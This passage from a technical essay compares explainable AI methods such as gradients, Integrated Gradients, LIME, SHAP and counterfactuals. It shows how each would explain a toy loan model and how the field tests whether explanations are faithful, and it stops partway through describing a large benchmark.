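# Comparing explainable AI methods on trust and security criteria

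## What saliency maps, surrogate models and counterfactuals tell a user

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave a particular output. Developers of a modern classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing the rules by hand. A training procedure then tunes the parameters until the outputs fit a large set of past examples. The trained function $f$ turns an input into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. XAI is needed because a person learns very little from reading the parameters one by one. Even the toy neural network with three inputs in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) has 941 parameters,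 and networks in commercial use have millions or more.

An explanation method is a procedure that produces something easier to read than the parameters, and its output is the explanation. A loan model small enough to check by hand shows what the main methods compute:

$$z = 0.8\cdot\text{income} + 0.5\cdot\text{savings} - 1.0\cdot\text{debt}$$

Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses the loan when $z$ is below 0. One applicant has an income of 0.2, savings of 0.5 and debt of 0.6. The score is 0.16 + 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.19, so the bank refuses. Strictly, this model needs no explanation method. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The model's simplicity makes it a useful example, because anyone can see what each method keeps and leaves out.

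A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the decision to refuse one applicant, and a global explanation covers the model's behavior over all applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that a person who wants a justification for one decision needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias or scientific insight needs a global one.

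Methods also differ in the access they require. White-box methods use the model's parameters, while black-box methods only send inputs and read the outputs, which is usually all an outside auditor of an online service can do. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* that a black-box method approximates the model's function and may miss information that the network's structure would supply. White-box methods avoid this approximation, but several work only with certain network designs.

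### Attributions computed inside the network

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a score for its contribution to the model's output. When the features are pixels, a heatmap of these scores over the image is called a saliency map.

The oldest recipe for deep networks is the plain gradient, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the slopes of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$:

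$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes every slope. For a color image, the map shows the largest absolute slope among the three color channels at each pixel, so a small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. For the loan model, the gradient is (0.8, 0.5, −1.0) for every applicant. Debt has the steepest slope, followed by income.

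Slopes mislead where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output that it alone determines. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything interesting (a black image, say). It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

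$$\text{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i f(x' + t\Delta)\,dt, \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

Here $\Delta$ is the feature-by-feature distance from the baseline to the input, $\partial_i f$ is the slope of $f$ in feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

In the flattened example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature's attribution is 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

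The loan model has the same gradient everywhere, so Integrated Gradients multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are (0.16, 0.25, −0.60), which sum to −0.19. Savings now rank above income, the reverse of their order by gradient. Both orderings are correct, because income has a larger coefficient than savings but this applicant's income is low.

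A feature's attribution can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show this with a linear model that has a 0/1 column for gender. Swapping which gender is coded as 0 changes nothing about the model or the person, yet with a zero baseline the attribution to gender is 0 under one coding and −10 under the other. A reader who saw only one of those numbers would draw a different conclusion about discrimination depending on which one it was.

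Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backward through the layers, so that the total stays constant from layer to layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large. A common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to prevent this. The loan model has a single layer, so debt's share of the score is (−0.60/−0.19) × (−0.19) = −0.60, which matches the zero-baseline result. This agreement reflects a known result, listed in Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that LRP-ε equals the gradient times the input on ReLU networks without constant (bias) terms. The equality fails if the network has bias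 terms or the analyst uses different rules in different layers. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey say LRP avoids this problem only under its standard rules and on particular architectures.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser grain. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and record in a grid, the feature map $A^k$, where filter $k$ responded. The method averages the gradient of the class score $f_c$ over the $Z$ positions $p$ of each map in the last convolutional layer, uses that average as the map's weight $a_k$, and adds up the weighted maps into a single map $L$:

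$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L_p = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k_p\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's ReLU discards every region that counts against the class, and software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture. The values do not sum to the score. Grad-CAM cannot produce a map for the refused loan applicant, because a loan application has no spatial layout and its model has no feature maps.

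### Surrogate models fitted from outside

A surrogate model is a simple model that an analyst fits to imitate a complex one. A local surrogate imitates it near one input. The best known method of this type is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It first rewrites the input as a list of parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image. It then switches off random subsets of these parts, queries the model on each altered input, and weights every result by its closeness to the original. Last, it fits a simple model $g$ to the weighted results:

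$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ is the list of parts switched on or off, $z$ is the corresponding real input, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weight, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. In their experiments $g$ is linear with at most $K$ nonzero weights, so the reader sees a short list. A typical run used 5,000 queries for one explanation, while a gradient needs only one backward pass.

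In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME put its weight on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed that the model would fail outside that dataset, despite its high accuracy. For images, LIME lists influential patches, but such a list can't show that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, since the tone is in every patch.

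LIME explains the loan decision differently depending on settings that a user would never see. If switching a feature off means setting it to zero, and the regression may keep all three features, it returns (0.16, 0.25, −0.60). An analyst who instead nudges the raw numbers slightly and regresses on those gets the gradient, (0.8, 0.5, −1.0). If the bank's system returns only "approve" or "refuse", the result is different again. Of the eight ways to switch three features on and off, the four that include debt lead to refusal and the other four to approval, so the fitted model puts its entire weight on debt. Income and savings drop out of the explanation, although enough of either would have secured the loan.

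SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with a rule from game theory. The Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and let $F$ be the set of all features. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

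The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order, so $\phi_i$ is the average contribution over all orders. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, which rules out exact computation beyond about 20 features for most models. Kernel SHAP instead estimates the values by running a LIME-style regression on a sample of sets, with weights chosen so that a regression on all the sets would return exact Shapley values.

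In the loan model, debt lowers the score by 0.60 regardless of which features are added before it, so Shapley values with a zero baseline match the Integrated Gradients values. The two methods can differ when features interact. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, acknowledge that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

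Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions at once. Roughly, the attributions must sum to the output, absent features must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit when the model changes to rely on it more. The theorem leaves open what "absent" means, and much of the argument over SHAP is about that. It therefore doesn't prove that SHAP gives the right explanation, although people often take it to. One convention fills in absent features with values from random other applicants. Another uses values typical of people who resemble this applicant on the features that are present. If income correlates with postcode, the second convention can assign credit to postcode even in a model that never uses it, as Chen and colleagues point out. The first avoids this, but it queries the model on combinations of values that may never occur in reality.

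SHAP's usual reference point is the average applicant, and for a linear model with independent features the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \text{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the coefficient and $\text{E}[x_i]$ the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 0.5, savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.3, for a score of 0.30. The refused applicant's attributions become (−0.24, 0.05, −0.30). The applicant's income of 0.2 had a positive attribution against a baseline of zero, but because it is below average, it now lowers the score almost as much as the debt does.

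A global surrogate imitates the model across its whole range of inputs. It is often a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions. An analyst collects many inputs, records the model's decision on each, fits a tree to those decisions and checks how often the tree and the model agree on new inputs. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of the field, describes a trade-off between a surrogate that people can read and a less readable one that represents the original model better. The trade-off is steep for the loan model. For applicants spread evenly over the whole range, the best tree with a single question is "refuse if debt exceeds 0.65", and it matches the bank's decision about 79% of the time. It wrongly approves the refused applicant, whose debt is 0.6. More questions would raise the agreement, but the true boundary is a slanted plane, which a tree can only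 approximate in steps.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Their method searches for the changed input $x'$ by trading two quantities against each other:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

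The first term penalizes outputs far from the target $y'$, and the second penalizes distance from the original input. The search starts with a small $\lambda$ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target. It does not require knowing how the model works internally, but it runs much faster with access to gradients.

The refused applicant needs a score of 0, the boundary at which the bank no longer refuses. By changing only one feature, the applicant could reach it by cutting debt by 0.19, raising income by about 0.24 or raising savings by 0.38. The smallest of these changes is the cut in debt, from 0.60 to 0.41.

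Which change is smallest depends on the distance $d$. Euclidean distance favors small changes to every feature, and here it gives an increase of 0.08 in income, an increase of 0.05 in savings and a cut of 0.10 in debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of its feature. This tends to alter few features, and a change adds less to the distance when people vary a lot on that feature. If incomes and savings vary twice as much as debts, the closest counterfactual for this applicant raises income and leaves savings and debt unchanged.

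Their own experiment shows that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce impossible advice. They trained the 941-parameter network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, the answer for one student was to raise a grade-point average of 2.7 to 8.4, which no student can have. After they rescaled each feature by its spread, the answer was 2.9 along with a much better exam score. For the Black students in their examples, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which is direct evidence that the prediction depended on race. But a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still matter, because each counterfactual shows only one way to change the prediction. In the loan model, for example, income matters even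 when the advice mentions only debt.

### One refusal, several questions

The refused applicant could receive any of these explanations, each computed without error:

| Explanation | Income | Savings | Debt | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.0 | How fast does the score move if this feature rises a little? |
| Attribution, zero baseline | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.60 | What separates this score from that of an applicant with zeros throughout? |
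| Attribution, average baseline | −0.24 | 0.05 | −0.30 | What separates this score from the average applicant's? |
| Attribution for the yes/no decision, zero baseline | 0 | 0 | −1 | Which features turn an approval into a refusal? |
| Counterfactual, unscaled distance | no change | no change | −0.19 | What is the least change that would secure the loan? |

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts explanation types by the question a user would ask the model, pairing attributions with "why?" and counterfactuals with "how to?". This sorting is helpful but too coarse, because four of the five rows above answer "why?" and disagree about whether income helped. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and the other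 choices behind the numbers. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the question first, because otherwise a method may score poorly for answering a different one.

### Judging an explanation

Once the question is fixed, researchers can test the answer on people or compute a score for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out this division in 2017, complaining that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They described two kinds of test with people. Application-grounded tests put real users on the real task. For instance, loan officers might review files with and without explanations while a researcher counts the errors they catch. Human-grounded tests give lay volunteers a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally grounded tests replace participants with automatic measures, such as the 79% agreement between the small tree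 and the loan model, or the number of questions in the tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought automatic measures most appropriate after experiments with people had shown that the quantity being measured matters.

According to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on automatic measures, researchers now mostly divide evaluation into human and automatic. The two kinds test different things. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, while plausibility is how well it matches what people expect, and an explanation can have one without the other. If an explanation of a loan refusal gives most of the weight to the applicant's postcode, either the explanation method has gone wrong or it has accurately exposed a bad model. Even an experienced loan officer cannot tell which from the explanation alone, because that requires comparing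 it with the model.

The criteria fall into two groups, depending on whether anyone involved is hostile. Trust criteria apply even when everyone is honest, and they include fidelity and stability. Stability is how little the explanation changes across repeated runs or small harmless changes to the input. Trust criteria also include two effects on people that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while appropriate reliance is the behavior of following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it.

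Security criteria assume an adversary. Robustness to attack is how well an explanation withstands deliberate attempts to falsify it. Coverage is whether a method gives a usable explanation for every input. It is a security criterion because, as Warnecke and colleagues warn, an attacker may submit inputs designed to corrupt or stall the explanation. They also count stability as a security criterion. Leakage is what an explanation reveals beyond the prediction itself. The refused applicant can recover the bank's entire model by dividing each zero-baseline attribution by the applicant's own figure for that input. Dividing 0.16 by 0.2, 0.25 by 0.5 and −0.60 by 0.6 gives the model's weights, which are 0.8, 0.5 and −1.0.

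## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Anyone with the bank's formula can check an explanation of the refusal by hand, because the formula has only three coefficients. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of parameters, because the true explanation of its output is unknown. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that researchers cannot verify a fidelity score either, because they compute it from an explanation they cannot verify.

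Inspecting an explanation more closely does not show whether it matches the model. An odd heatmap may accurately reflect a faulty model or misrepresent a sound one. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a sensible heatmap is ambiguous too, since a bad method can produce one for a bad model. A user who judges by appearance may reject a good model or keep trusting a flawed one.

Researchers can treat the explanation as a prediction about the model and test it with an experiment. For instance, if debt drove a refusal, removing the debt should change the decision.

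### Deleting features

The most popular experiment removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and watches the output. Removal needs a fill-in value, because the model still expects a number for every feature. The loan model gives these scores when one feature at a time takes the value zero, or the value of the average applicant:

| Feature deleted | Score with zero as the fill-in | Score with the average as the fill-in |
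|---|---|---|
| None | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Income | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| Savings | −0.44 | −0.24 |
| Debt | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Deleting debt turns the refusal into an approval under both fill-ins, and deleting savings strengthens the refusal under both. Whether deleting income strengthens or weakens the refusal depends on the fill-in, just as the sign of income's attribution depended on the baseline. The changes in each column equal the attributions for the matching baseline with their signs reversed, so each set of attributions passes the deletion test that uses the same baseline but has the wrong sign for income in the other test.

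A deletion test removes pixels from a photograph in the order the saliency map ranks them and plots the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the top-ranked ones first, so a larger area is better.

Because the bank refused the loan, the loan model's deletion curve follows the support for refusal, −z, which starts at 0.19. The zero-baseline attribution ranks debt first, then income, then savings, because income counts against the refusal less than savings do. Deleting the features in that order changes the support to −0.41, then −0.25, then 0. The gradient ranks savings ahead of income, which gives −0.41, −0.16 and 0. The attribution's curve is lower, so it scores better than the gradient on this test, even though both describe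 the same formula correctly.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that this is a general feature of linear models. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the change, get the best possible deletion scores when the fill-in is zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, score best when the test adds uniform noise to a feature instead of zeroing it. This is because zeroing a feature changes a linear score by the coefficient times the applicant's value, whereas adding noise changes it by the coefficient times the noise, regardless of the applicant's value.

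They also ran the test on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using more than 15 attribution methods, over 2,000 photographs, and fill-ins that included noise, constant colors and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed substantially with the fill-in, so a developer could choose a fill-in that favors a particular method.

The insertion ranking was much more stable, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still very unlike anything in the training data. At that stage, a method scores well if it quickly restores something that looks like a photograph, regardless of which fill-in was used.

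The best-known objection to deletion tests is that they can give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. The loan formula works the same way for every input, even an applicant with no income and no savings. But a network has learned only from real photographs, so its behavior on a photograph full of gray holes may be a poor guide to its behavior on the original. If the score drops, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained from scratch on such damaged images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network could not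 use it.

One response is to look for a better fill-in for the removed parts of an image. Picard and colleagues required a fill-in to remove information and keep the image close to the training data, but none of the existing fill-ins they tried did both. They then generated images designed to leave the network's last hidden layer at zero, which reduced the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

Redundant features cause a different problem. Suppose another bank refuses anyone who has either a high debt or a past default, and an applicant has both. Deleting either feature alone changes nothing, so a test that deletes one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered, unlike a test that deletes both together. Shapley values handle this case better because they average over many combinations of features, whereas a deletion curve tests only the combinations reached by deleting features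 in one ranked order.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a stronger answer to the gray-hole objection, called ROAR (remove and retrain). The analyst computes a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average color. The analyst then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network has seen gray holes throughout its training, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. The lower the accuracy, the better the saliency method was at finding the pixels most useful for identifying the class.

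The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, with all the useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ordinary deletion test gave a completely wrong ranking a good score. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to disappear.

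The full experiment covered 18 ways of estimating importance on three photograph collections, with five networks trained for each setting. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) did no better than removing pixels at random. Classic SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. The only two families of methods that clearly beat random removal were a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

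ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps, so this result doesn't prove that the basic methods are worthless. Suppose the bank's files contain a second column that always equals the applicant's debt, and the bank's model ignores it. An accurate explanation names the original debt column. If an analyst removes that column and retrains, the new model uses the duplicate and accuracy doesn't change, so the explanation looks wrong even though it correctly described the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that an analyst should remove features at many levels, because accuracy will fall sharply once the last copy is gone. This detects redundancy in the data but doesn't show which copy the original model used.

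Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further weakness, which I think is the more damaging one. They removed pixels from bird photographs without using any model, either scattered at random or in one random rectangle. With half the pixels removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. A solid block hides a bird better than scattered dots do, so ROAR gives better scores to maps that produce solid blocks.

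They confirmed this by blurring saliency maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second smoothing filter improved it in 74. On ROAD, a later variant intended to remove some of ROAR's confounding factors, the two filters improved the score in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons. A method can evidently rank higher on these tests by producing smoother maps.

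### Randomizing the model

Another approach damages the model instead of changing the input. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the saliency maps before and after each step. The label test shuffles the labels of the training set, so that a picture of a shoe might be labeled "shirt", and trains a network until it has memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It then compares that network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

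The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks outlines without using a trained model, so an engineer could not rely on them to debug a network.

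The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The absolute values stayed similar, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization. This similarity arises mostly because both methods multiply gradients by the input. A black pixel has the value zero, so with a black baseline its attribution is zero regardless of the weights. The outline of a handwritten digit on a black background therefore remains visible however much the model is randomized.

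Critics dispute how much these results prove. According to Hedström and colleagues, several independent groups have found confounding factors in the parameter test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves gradients unmodified during the backward pass did respond to randomization, and notes that some of the behavior depends on how the analyst draws the random weights.

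The larger limitation is that a wrong method can easily pass. A method that reported every gradient with its sign reversed would respond to randomization exactly as the gradient does, while wrongly suggesting that the refused applicant should borrow more. Passing therefore does not show that a method is right, though the test can rule methods out, and the evidence against Guided Backpropagation is strong.

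### Data with known answers

Researchers who lack the true explanation can try to build a test case that has a known one. Several methods do this, and they differ in the source they use for the true explanation.

The simplest test has annotators outline the object in each photograph and measures how much of the saliency map falls inside the outline. This rewards explanations that look plausible to people, whether or not they match the model. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", annotators would have marked words about religion, so LIME's accurate explanation would have scored close to zero. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make the same point about experts, who will reject a correct explanation if the model uses a real statistical pattern that no expert has noticed yet.

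A better way is to use data in which researchers have planted the informative feature themselves, so they know where it is. Haufe and colleagues list benchmarks in which researchers changed the color of one part of an object to define the class, or added artificial lesions to brain scans. Hedström and colleagues object that the trained network may still not use the planted feature in the expected way, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would reveal the correct explanation. This objection is weaker when the planted feature is the only source of information and the network is accurate, because the network must then be using that feature, although it may also use others.

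The remaining option is to build the model as well as the data. In the loan formula, for example, a method that assigns importance to a feature with a coefficient of zero has made a definite mistake. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, adapts unit tests from software engineering, which are small checks with definite right answers. It argues that the usual measures give only a rough idea of how a method compares with its competitors and don't measure its absolute quality. However, success on small constructed cases may not carry over to a large trained network.

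### Should an attribution name a suppressor?

Planted-answer tests have exposed a disagreement about what the right answer is. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a case with two features:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

The model has to predict the signal, which is +1 or −1. The second feature contains no information about the signal, so a model that used it alone would be guessing. But the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the features are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 4 and −3, so the uninformative second feature gets almost as much weight as the first.

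Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading, and an explanation of its output will include age.

Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals among the popular methods that assign importance to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same behaviour in simulations, but notes that the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

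Deletion tests don't detect this problem. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, removing $x_2$ from the model raises the mean squared error from 0 to 9 and removing $x_1$ raises it to 10, so the two features look about equally important. More generally, Wilming and colleagues show that when the noise in the two features has correlation $c$, a deletion test assigns the suppressor an importance of $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, where $s_1$ is the standard deviation of the noise in $x_1$ and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. This is zero only when the noise in the two features is uncorrelated or $x_1$ has no noise. Retraining the model after deletion, as ROAR does, doesn't help much. If the noise is normally distributed, a model retrained on $x_1$ alone is right about 63% of the time, down from 100%, so $x_2$ still looks important.

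Haufe and colleagues think that for most purposes an attribution should not name $x_2$. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method should give importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. Their reason is that readers could otherwise draw false conclusions from explanations. A doctor who sees "age" will conclude that age predicts the disease. A regulator who sees "gender" in a hiring model will conclude that the model favors one gender, when it may be using gender to remove a gender-related distortion from another feature. One method that meets the requirement here is Pattern, which reports the covariance between each feature and the model's output, 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

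The opposing argument is that the model does compute with $x_2$. If someone mistypes the value of $x_2$ in the file, the output changes, and an engineer who had relied on Pattern would not know why. Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "changing the feature". It can mean that the actual noise rises, which raises both features and leaves the output the same, or that only the entry for $x_2$ changes, which changes the output.

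Fidelity means matching what the model computes, so a faithful attribution has to name the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues are right that this doesn't support any conclusion about the disease or the applicant. I think their argument is strong against the usual interpretation of attributions but weaker against the attributions themselves. Before a benchmark can score a method on suppressors, its designers have to decide whether they are asking about the model or about what it predicts.

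### Checking surrogates and counterfactuals

Surrogate models and counterfactuals are easier to check because they describe the model's outputs, which anyone can obtain by querying it.

The test of a surrogate is how often it agrees with the model on new inputs. In the loan example, the one-question tree's 79% agreement should be compared with that of a rule that approves everyone. If applicants are spread evenly over the whole range, the bank approves about 64% of them, so this rule would agree 64% of the time without explaining anything. If the bank approved 95% of applicants, the same rule would agree 95% of the time.

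Agreement also depends on which inputs the analyst chooses. A local surrogate such as LIME may match the model well in a small neighborhood and badly in a slightly larger one, and there is no natural size for the neighborhood. The same output can have different causes. If postcode closely follows debt in the bank's files, a tree that splits on postcode will match the bank's decisions about as often as a tree that splits on debt. The trees would differ only on applicants with an unusual combination of the two. If an analyst invents such applicants, the objection about inputs outside the training data applies again.

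Checking a counterfactual takes one query to the model, to see whether the changed input changes the output as predicted. For instance, cutting the refused applicant's debt to 0.41 does bring the score to 0, where the bank no longer refuses. Researchers call such a counterfactual valid. No other kind of explanation can be tested so directly, because a counterfactual is only the claim that one particular change is enough to change the output.

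Validity is therefore easy to achieve. Any approved applicant's file is a valid counterfactual for any refused applicant, however different the two are. The law student's grade-point average of 8.4 was also valid, since it moved the network's prediction to the target. Haufe and colleagues add that a change that produces the desired prediction may have no effect in the real world. For example, treating a symptom can lower a predicted risk of disease without affecting the disease. This should matter to a patient, even if it may not matter to a bank applicant who only wants approval.

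### How often the measures disagree

With so many imperfect tests, it would be reassuring if they at least pointed the same way. They often don't. The loan formula already produces a conflict. Deletion with a zero fill-in ranked the zero-baseline attribution above the gradient. A second popular measure, infidelity, reverses the order:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \text{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

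Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $s$ is the score, and $I$ is a random change to the input. The measure is the average squared error when the attributions are used as slopes to predict how much the score will change, so lower is better. For a linear model, the gradient predicts every change exactly and scores 0, but the zero-baseline attribution does not.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three fidelity measures, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the named features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

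The bank that dislikes both debt and defaults can serve as an illustration. Suppose its model adds 0.6 to the probability of refusal if the applicant has a high debt or a past default, with nothing extra for having both, and adds 0.3 for a short employment record. An applicant with all three has a probability of 0.9. One explanation names the debt and another names the employment record:

| Feature named | Drop when removed (higher is better) | Drop when only it is kept (lower is better) |
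|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0 | 0.3 |
| Employment record | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The employment record is the better explanation when judged by comprehensiveness, and the debt is better when judged by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken. "Because of your debt" can mean that the bank would have been less likely to refuse without the debt, or that the debt alone would take the bank most of the way to a refusal. The wording fits both meanings, so whoever picks the measure decides which one is tested. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that they differ in the inputs they compare, in what counts as a good response and in how they combine the results. Two of the eight come from OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues that combines synthetic data with 11 measures of fidelity and stability. An explanation scores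 well on one of the two if disturbing its top-ranked features changes the prediction a lot, and on the other if disturbing the remaining features changes it little.

The largest comparison shows how common such conflicts are. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built LATEC, a benchmark that applies 17 attribution methods and 20 measures to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. It covers nine datasets and nine network designs, for 7,560 combinations and about 327,000 saliency maps. For each method, they tested whether the measures ranked it similarly or whether its ranks were as scattered as random numbers.

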